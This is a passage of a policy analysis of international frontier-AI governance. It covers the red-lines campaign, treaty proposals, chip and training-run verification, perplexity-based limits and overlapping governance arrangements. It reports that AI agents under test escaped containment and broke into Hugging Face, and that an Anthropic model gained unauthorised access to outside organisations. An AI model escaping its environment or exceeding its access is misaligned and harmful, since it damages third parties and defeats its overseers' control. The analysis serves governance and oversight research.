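### Red lines, and a framework centred on the UN

More than 300 prominent people have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN in September 2025. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. The campaign's examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

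The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easy to sign, and the signatories range from former presidents to the Chinese developer Z.ai. Most of the difficulty is in defining the lines. One suggested line would forbid systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". AI agents already do much of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If one manager's approval of a year's research programme counted as authorisation, neither company would have to change anything.

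*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes institutions and policies for a system with the UN at its centre. The system would be open to all countries, and equal access to AI is one of its aims. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration. Contributors include staff from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese research institutes.

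The World Internet Conference report also describes export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that has not effectively stopped AI from spreading. It therefore rejects the main incentive in Belfield's plan. A Chinese government that agreed with the report would be unlikely to join an agency that could cut off its supply of chips.

The table compares the three proposals that come closest to describing a treaty.

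| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Red lines campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | American allies first, probably without China | United States and China in charge; all countries invited | All countries, or a willing group to begin with |
| Banned or licensed | Licences for the largest training runs | Ban on large runs and on some research; licences for medium runs | Bans on uses and behaviours still to be chosen; licences for advanced systems |
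| Verification | Chip registry, remote monitoring, later inspections | Declared data centres, inspectors on site, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | Audits by an independent technical body |
| Penalties | Loss of chip imports; companies may face sanctions | Economic sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt a project | Severe penalties under national law |
| Benefits of joining | Advanced chips, skills, computing power | Supervised use of AI chips, security | Protection against companies moving to laxer countries |

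The vague phrase "stronger action" covers the most dangerous part of the halt. If sanctions fail, Scher and colleagues would allow countries to escalate to "other means at their disposal", which could presumably include sabotage or an attack on a data centre. They argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, but a government that doubted this would see such an attack as an act of war.

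### From a statement of intent to an obligation

Governments seldom go straight from a declaration to a detailed treaty. They can first agree a framework treaty with general duties, then add stricter protocols. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which limited no chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987 and in force from January 1989, limited the gases damaging the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Belfield would restrict chips. An AI framework might start with a duty to report large training runs, and a protocol could cap them once governments trusted the reports. The Council of Europe convention is a poor base for this because it excludes defence and China cannot sign it.

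A small club of countries can also start an agreement and let others join later. In June 1985 five European countries agreed at Schengen to phase out checks at their shared borders. They signed a detailed convention in 1990, the first borders opened under it in 1995, and the area had 29 members by 2025. The founders benefited from free travel while their neighbours stayed out. A club that capped AI training would not have that advantage, because a developer outside it could overtake the members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A club is better suited to rules that members can apply to whatever they buy, such as a requirement for independent tests.

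The third route is for countries to pass similar laws and accept each other's test results. OECD members did this for chemicals in 1981, with a binding decision to accept safety data from any member's laboratory that followed common methods. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in both Germany and Japan does not have to repeat animal tests. The OECD opened the system to other countries in 1997, and India and Brazil later joined.

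This is probably the most practical route to licensing, because the Network's members have already learned a good deal about making test results comparable. However, it works only where the law requires a test, as EU law does for the most powerful models. Britain and the United States have no national equivalent.

### What inspectors could check

The red lines campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can agree on bans. But the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. The United States and China would probably not stop training large models without a way to catch each other cheating.

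| What to check | How | By whom | What is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers, sales records, location signals | Chip makers and sellers report; inspectors audit samples | Record-keeping could start now; security features on the chips need development |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Intelligence agencies and inspectors | Large sites are easy to find, small ones much harder |
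| Training runs | Reading code and data; cryptographic checks on what chips compute | Inspectors on site, later remote monitors | Inspectors would need physical access; remote checks are at an early stage |
| Test results | A second team repeats the test | Government testing institutes | Feasible for simple automated tests, less so for agents |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, auditors inside companies | National agencies, with American and Chinese interviewers | Mostly untried for AI |

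Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Location checks would add a test that is hard to fake. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. The chip's owner could delay the reply but could not make it travel faster than light. If someone had smuggled a chip from Frankfurt to Shanghai, its reply to a computer in Frankfurt would therefore arrive more than 50 milliseconds late.

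A lower limit on training compute is harder to police. A thousand H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month at 40% of their top speed. They would draw little more than a megawatt, too little to stand out among ordinary data centres. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take a hundred times as many chips and more than 100 megawatts.

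Scher and colleagues propose requiring countries to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to complete a banned training run. Finding the chips that companies had already bought would be the hardest part, and both governments would suspect each other of hiding some.

Research would be even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if an agreement controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Inspectors would have some help, because researchers need computers to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. As AI agents take over more of the work, interviews with people will probably reveal less, and records of what the agents did will matter more.

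Companies may resist even the checks that are feasible. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Under the halt treaty, a Chinese inspector could read the training code of an American developer. The draft would require a log of what inspectors saw and forbid them to remove data, but they could still remember useful ideas from the code.

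### Perplexity and the choice of a measure

A limit also needs a measure that tracks what models can do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the red lines call, suggested perplexity as the measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. If it always gave the correct one a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model that always gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

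On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

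Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the FLOP count falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considered perplexity a better basis than computing power, though not necessarily the right one.

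Such a limit could quickly become urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If governments had set a limit 0.1 below the loss of the best model at the time, developers would have taken about four and a half years to reach it at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

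The figures are also hard to compare with other companies' because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. A shared limit would require testing every model on the same text, and a model trained on that text would score too well. An outside tester could keep the text secret, but companies would have to give that tester access to unreleased models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

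A company that has reached the limit could leave its base model unchanged and spend its whole budget on reinforcement learning for hacking. The result might be far more dangerous, yet its measured perplexity would not change. Kaplan's objections are convincing if perplexity is the only measure, but OpenAI's proposal allows for others. A combination of perplexity, total computing power and tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to game, although each extra measure would give negotiators something else to dispute.

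### Should the rules be binding?

The best-known analysis of this choice is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. They call an agreement "hard" if its obligations are binding and precise, and a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply them. Weakening any of these features makes the agreement softer. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in all three respects. A treaty can also be fairly soft if its duties are vague and no third party can rule on a breach.

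Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more credible, because a government that breaks them faces worse consequences. Credibility matters most when a country would suffer badly if others cheated. A government that halted its own developers would be in that position, but one that only shared test methods would lose little if its partners stopped sharing theirs. Binding rules are also more likely to survive a change of government.

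Treaties can end too. Scher and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as precedents for verification, but the United States withdrew from the first in 2002 and the second in 2019.

The case for soft law is that governments can agree on it faster, more of them will join because they give up less control, and they can revise it easily when they learn more. These advantages seem especially valuable for AI, since nobody knows which risks will matter most in five years. Abbott and Snidal think soft law sometimes leads to hard law but is often worth having for its own sake.

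AI is advancing so quickly that a treaty that takes years to enter into force is risky. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. If an AI treaty took as long and training efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at the treaty's computing limit could by then achieve what would have required about a hundred times as much computing power when governments signed.

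Yet soft law on frontier AI has not been fast either. The Seoul ministers never produced their thresholds, even though these needed no ratification. The red lines campaign would accept a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement as a first step by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left there is no public sign of either. Making the text non-binding does not resolve governments' disagreement about what to limit.

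Binding law can also change quickly if its drafters plan for it. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits on the main ozone-destroying gases to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect in 1991 without new ratifications. Under the halt treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a FLOP threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

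A licensing treaty could therefore bind its members to duties that will not quickly become outdated, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors, and let a technical body update the numerical thresholds. Governments could try out the thresholds in a non-binding agreement first. Starting with a non-binding agreement would not work for a halt, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop its developers in return for a promise that the other could drop without notice.

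## Where the arrangements support each other, overlap and leave gaps

No treaty on frontier AI exists yet, so governments have to work with the arrangements they already have. The Bletchley signatories hoped a research network would complement all the other arrangements. Comparing the arrangements by function and membership gives an idea of how well they complement one another in practice.

### What each arrangement does

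In the table, "done" means the participants have carried out a function at least once, "promised" means they have said they will, and "absent" means they have done neither. The table leaves out the Manchester Compact, which is still one government's proposal.

| Arrangement | Assess science | Test models | Share confidential findings | Warn of incidents | Set rules | Check compliance | Help poorer countries |
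|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Done | Absent | Promised |
| The Network | Absent | Done | Promised | Absent | Done | Absent | Promised |
| UK-US memorandum | Absent | Done | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Absent | Promised | Absent | Promised | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G7 code and OECD reports | Absent | Absent | Absent | Promised | Done | Absent | Absent |
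| Council of Europe convention | Absent | Promised | Absent | Promised | Promised | Promised | Absent |
| International AI Safety Report | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| WAICO | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Promised | Absent | Promised |

Some of these entries overstate progress. All the rules marked "done" are voluntary, and the Network's rules cover only how to test models. The American treasury secretary's speech is the main evidence that the United States and China will share testing methods. Under the G7 code, developers should share information about incidents but can decide whom to tell.

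Eight of the 63 cells are "done", 12 are "promised" and 43 are "absent". An absence is not necessarily a fault, since some arrangements don't need every function. The UN Panel, for example, doesn't need to keep company secrets. Columns with no "done" cell matter more. No arrangement has yet warned a government of an incident or checked whether anyone kept a promise, although five have set rules or promised to, more than for any other function. Governments have been most active where acting is easiest for them, because a voluntary rule requires only a text, while a warning can embarrass the government that sends it.

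The American warning to Britain about cryptography did get through, but by way of the much older Five Eyes partnership.

### Who belongs to what

The next table shows how many countries each pair of groups has in common, according to published lists. It leaves out the European Union and counts New Zealand as a signatory of the Declaration. For WAICO, it uses the 37 founding members on the August 2026 list.

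| | Declaration | Network | G7 | Global Partnership on AI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (29 countries) | – | 9 | 7 | 20 | 4 |
| Network (9) | 9 | – | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| G7 (7) | 7 | 5 | – | 7 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI (44) | 20 | 8 | 7 | – | 3 |
| WAICO (37) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – |

Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States belong to all the groups except WAICO, which has no G7 member. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya are the only Declaration signatories in WAICO. Among WAICO's members, Kenya is also in the Network, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also in the Global Partnership. Four G7 countries have signed the Council of Europe convention themselves, and the other three are covered through the EU. Georgia has signed both the convention and the WAICO treaty.

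Of the UN's 193 members, 84 belong to at least one of the five groups and 109 belong to none. Of the 84, 31 belong only to WAICO. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 states were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. The two counts use different lists, so they do not show a trend, but both show a small group of rich countries in nearly all the arrangements and a large group of countries in none.

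Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found a related pattern when they coded 15 AI bodies and texts by whom they admit and what they emphasise. Those that screen members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to sovereignty and development. The researchers coded WAICO from China's plans, before it had a treaty, so its entry reflects intentions. The membership counts still support the pattern, because WAICO has recruited mainly from outside the groups that work on safety.

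### What a country in two groups can carry between them

Kenya could help connect the Network and WAICO. Its officials can take the Network's published guidance to Shanghai, along with what Kenyan experts learned from testing models in Kiswahili. Once the WAICO treaty is in force and Kenya has ratified it, they can also propose a working group on testing and vote for it.

They cannot take unpublished results about a company's model without permission, and they may have few such results, because the Network's members have no duty to share them with one another. Kenya also cannot speak for the Network. It cannot easily get the Network an observer seat either, because the WAICO treaty mentions only countries and intergovernmental organisations, and the Network is a loose group of institutes with no treaty. Singapore or Britain could apply separately for observer seats.

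Staffing may be the biggest constraint. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute in August 2025, and that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A handful of Kenyan officials would probably have to do this work on top of their other duties.

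Georgia's position is different because a legal duty applies whichever group a country is dealing with. Suppose Georgia ratifies the convention, it enters into force, and a Georgian ministry then uses WAICO to find a Chinese system for assessing benefit claims. The ministry would still have to let applicants challenge its decisions, even though WAICO has no such rule. But Georgia could not use the convention to demand test results from the Chinese government, because China is not a party to it.

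Some countries gain influence from standing between groups. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and identifies three ways of doing this: delaying and hedging, siding with a bloc on selected issues, and mediating between different norms. Of the three countries, Singapore seems to be the best mediator on AI safety. It led much of the Network's joint testing and has brought Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on research priorities. But a mediator may have mixed motives, since its influence would shrink if the two sides began to talk directly.

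### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack but did not know who was responsible.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, dates the attack to 11–13 July and mentions that the FBI became involved. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Until then, a foreign official relying on public information could not tell whether the attacker was a criminal, a hostile state or a company that had lost control of a test.

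The clearest duty to tell a government about the incident came from EU law, not from any of the nine arrangements. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that this incident was reportable and noted that OpenAI had told the AI Office about it. The paper warned that the Act may not cover future incidents. Californian officials said state law did not require a report.

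Even the European duty has unclear limits. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these events. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described a separate incident, known as RubyGems, that OpenAI had not formally reported, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting.

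The table shows what the nine arrangements required and allowed in July.

| Arrangement | Duty to warn a government | What participants could have done voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None | OpenAI could have briefed the governments that announced its Seoul commitments |
| The Network | None | Any member that knew could have alerted the other nine |
| UK-US memorandum | None, only an intention to share information | The American institute could have briefed the British one, if its contract with OpenAI allowed |
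| US-China dialogue and channel | None; the two governments agreed on the channel in September | American diplomats could have told China that the attack was an accident |
| G7 code and OECD reports | None | OpenAI could have followed the code's advice and told any government it chose |
| Council of Europe convention | None, because it was not in force | Signatories could have exchanged information as the treaty describes |
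| International AI Safety Report | None | The writers could examine the incident in their next edition |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | None | The Panel could issue a short brief on the incident |
| WAICO | None; the first countries signed its treaty on 16 July | Founding members could have shared what was public |

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had told the maker of the faulty software about the flaw. In an update a week later, it promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services. It did not mention notifying a government in either statement.

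The report to the AI Office may also not have gone much further, as there is no public sign that the AI Office passed it on. The AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the Network's other members are not regulators, so they may not qualify, even though the AI Office meets them regularly.

The AI Office could at least ask companies for more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the office had sent information requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests also concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office's enforcement powers had taken effect only in August, after the break-in.

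If the agents had broken into a hospital in Jakarta instead, the AI Act would still have required OpenAI to notify the EU. None of the arrangements would have required anyone to warn Indonesia, although it had endorsed the Declaration and was about to help found WAICO.

### What theory predicts about overlapping agreements

Political scientists call a set of arrangements like this a regime complex, which Raustiala and Victor (2004) defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They introduced the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, a study of who owns seeds and plant genes. They found five sets of international rules, covering plant breeders' rights, farming, crop research, trade and biodiversity.

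Raustiala and Victor expected states in a regime complex to take an issue to whichever forum suited them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Older agreements would limit what negotiators could put in new ones, and rules from separate negotiations would sometimes conflict. To avoid open conflict, negotiators would choose broad wording and leave the details until governments put it into practice.

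Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, placed such arrangements between a single institution with comprehensive rules and a set of bodies with hardly any links to each other. They argued that countries' interests in climate policy differed too much for a single institution to work. In their view, a regime complex could adapt more easily, but it would still have to meet standards such as coherence, clear rules, accountability and sound knowledge.

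One objection is that the theory assumes a single subject. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI is a separate field in which states follow a different logic, so the theory does not fit it. The function table partly supports this, because the two governments that tested unreleased models together did so without the larger groups. But the two fields overlap in practice. The same European office regulates general-purpose models and takes part in the Network, and a test of advanced agents inside one company became a security problem for another. The theory therefore still seems useful, and the two tables allow a rough test of its main predictions.

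#### Division of labour

The arrangements divide some of the work between them. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models, while the Network has worked out how to compare tests of public ones. The Safety Report dropped several subjects partly because the UN Panel would cover them, and WAICO plans to concentrate on capacity-building. Keohane and Victor would expect this, since different problems suit different groups.

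Nobody divided the tasks among the arrangements, and the unpopular tasks went undone. No arrangement has a working system for warnings or compliance. Governments also have no common manager who would notice when two arrangements are writing guidelines and none is handling emergencies.

#### Duplication

The two scientific assessments overlap, though they share people and now differ in scope. The rules for companies overlap more. A developer like OpenAI describes much of the same safety work in its Seoul framework, its OECD report and its EU paperwork. This repetition is a nuisance for a large company, but a small one may skip the voluntary documents.

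Keeping up with all these arrangements is probably harder for small governments. Kenya, for example, has reasons to send officials to the AI summits, the Network, the UN Dialogue and WAICO, each of which has its own documents and meetings. A large foreign ministry can follow them all, but a country with three AI experts has to choose. Such countries are therefore the least able to influence these groups, even though they need the most help from them.

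#### Choosing the friendliest forum

The evidence best supports the prediction of forum shopping. The United States voted against the membership of the UN Panel and refused to sign the Paris statement, but it has hosted the Network, used its G20 presidency to promote light regulation and negotiated directly with China. China is outside the Network and the Global Partnership, but it supports the UN bodies and has founded its own organisation.

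The American government also changed a forum to suit itself. It signed the New Delhi Declaration, which left out the wording it had reportedly disliked in Paris. Changing a forum is easier than founding a new organisation, but only a country that others badly want to include can do it.

Smaller countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Serbia have joined groups on both sides rather than choosing the friendlier one, which is sensible when nobody knows which group will be useful. Companies can also choose which arrangements to take part in. For example, xAI made the Seoul commitments but has never filed an OECD report.

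#### Conflicting rules

The rules have rarely conflicted openly so far, mainly because few of them are binding. Negotiators have used the broad wording that Raustiala and Victor predicted, such as the frequent "as appropriate". The Council of Europe convention also has a clause on how it fits with other agreements, which Raustiala and Victor predicted too.

Conflicts could still develop by accident. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace gases that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be a serious climate problem because they trap a great deal of heat. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Something similar could happen if WAICO helped poorer countries use powerful downloadable models while the Manchester Compact tried to restrict dangerous models to vetted users. Both policies have reasonable aims, but no body is responsible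 for reconciling them.

### One central body or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade and environmental agreements to weigh the pros and cons of a single international body for AI. Such a body would have more political power. The World Trade Organization, for example, has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single body could also prevent contradictory policies, and countries would save money by attending one set of meetings.

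The main arguments against a central body are that it would be slow to create and hard to change. For example, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986. A central body would also have to choose between strict rules, which drive countries away, and rules that everyone accepts, which tend to be weak. Cihon and colleagues thought that locking in a badly designed body could be worse than having many separate ones.

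They advised researchers to monitor in the meantime whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Almost seven years later, there is little conflict and some coordination, such as the merger of the OECD's AI work with the Global Partnership. The gaps are filling slowly. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, but there is no sign yet that it works.

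This record somewhat strengthens the case for a central body, since separate groups have had three years to organise warnings and have not done so. But the two tables also support the concern that wider membership means weaker commitments. Only a group of two governments has shared findings on unreleased models, and the 91 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration accepted no task as demanding as that. A central body open to all would probably resemble the New Delhi group more than the British-American one, if the United States agreed to join at all.

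Several researchers therefore prefer to improve what exists. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) proposed strengthening the weak regime complex by giving its institutions more capacity and coordinating them better. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* went further, arguing that the present decentralised efforts are beneficial and that attempts to consolidate them are premature. That assessment is too favourable, because the arrangements did not require anyone to warn a foreign government about runaway agents. Keohane (2010), in a lecture on climate policy, was more cautious and thought that an ideal comprehensive system would be better, but that a regime complex was the best that politics allowed.

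Flexibility also does not guarantee speed. Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to expect the emerging climate arrangements to cut emissions fast enough to meet widely discussed goals. AI is changing much faster than the climate, so the same weakness could matter sooner.

Chesterman thinks the debate over design can distract from power. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards, and they may have little reason to help a common system. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on states, which still set the international agenda and decide what the final texts contain. The Hugging Face case fits both views. OpenAI largely controlled what the public learned and when, but the AI Office could demand answers because OpenAI wants to sell its models in Europe. A central body without similar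 power over companies would be no better informed than the existing bodies.

Reviewing how the different bodies interact is a small job that could be centralised without a new treaty. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board do it regularly. The reviewer would need no power over governments. It could publish a yearly list of who is working on what, which tasks two groups are both doing, and which tasks nobody has taken on. Nobody appears to have this job at present.

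### Links that would make the parts complementary

**Common test methods** are the most advanced link between the arrangements. The Network has published its guidance, so anyone can use it, including governments that cannot join. Interest in comparable tests extends beyond its members. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report, recommends coordinating safety evaluations so that results are comparable and open to review. A Chinese institute could use the Network's guidance to test a downloadable model and publish its score next to a British one. If the scores differed, the two teams could look for the reason, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024. Neither side would have to share secrets or join the other's group.

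**A shared definition of an AI incident** is closer than the diplomatic texts suggest. The World Internet Conference report defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" list much the same harms. The American and Chinese governments could adopt what these definitions share for their channel instead of drafting a new one.

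All three definitions depend on harm, so they could exclude an agent that escaped from a test and was caught before it damaged anything. Aviation engineers learn a great deal from near misses, so a useful definition would also include a serious loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

A common definition will not help governments that never hear about incidents, and governments can share through an international channel only what companies have told them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in exchanging information on risks across borders and in holding joint exercises.

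**Observer seats** barely exist. The WAICO treaty allows them, but it is not yet in force. The closest working example is the Safety Report, for which the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate reviewers alongside national governments. An observer would hear about plans early enough to prevent duplication, but would not receive confidential results. If the Network invited an official from the UN Panel's office to its meetings, the Panel could learn, before writing its next report, which tests the members no longer trusted.

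**Using one body's findings in another's decisions** is the link with the most potential, but so far it consists mainly of one document referring to another. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report, but the summary of the first Global Dialogue left out the Panel's warning about control. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a way to trace such connections by identifying "anchors", which provide a foundation, and "hooks", which build on it. The G7 reporting framework, for example, connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, but no regulator has to act on what companies report to the OECD.

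The AI Office could put one of these paper links into practice by announcing that it will judge developers' tests by the Network's guidance, which it helped to agree on. A developer that used the same questions to tune its prompts and to produce its final score would then have to repeat the test or explain its method to a regulator that can fine it. This would require no new treaty and no new powers for the Network's other members.
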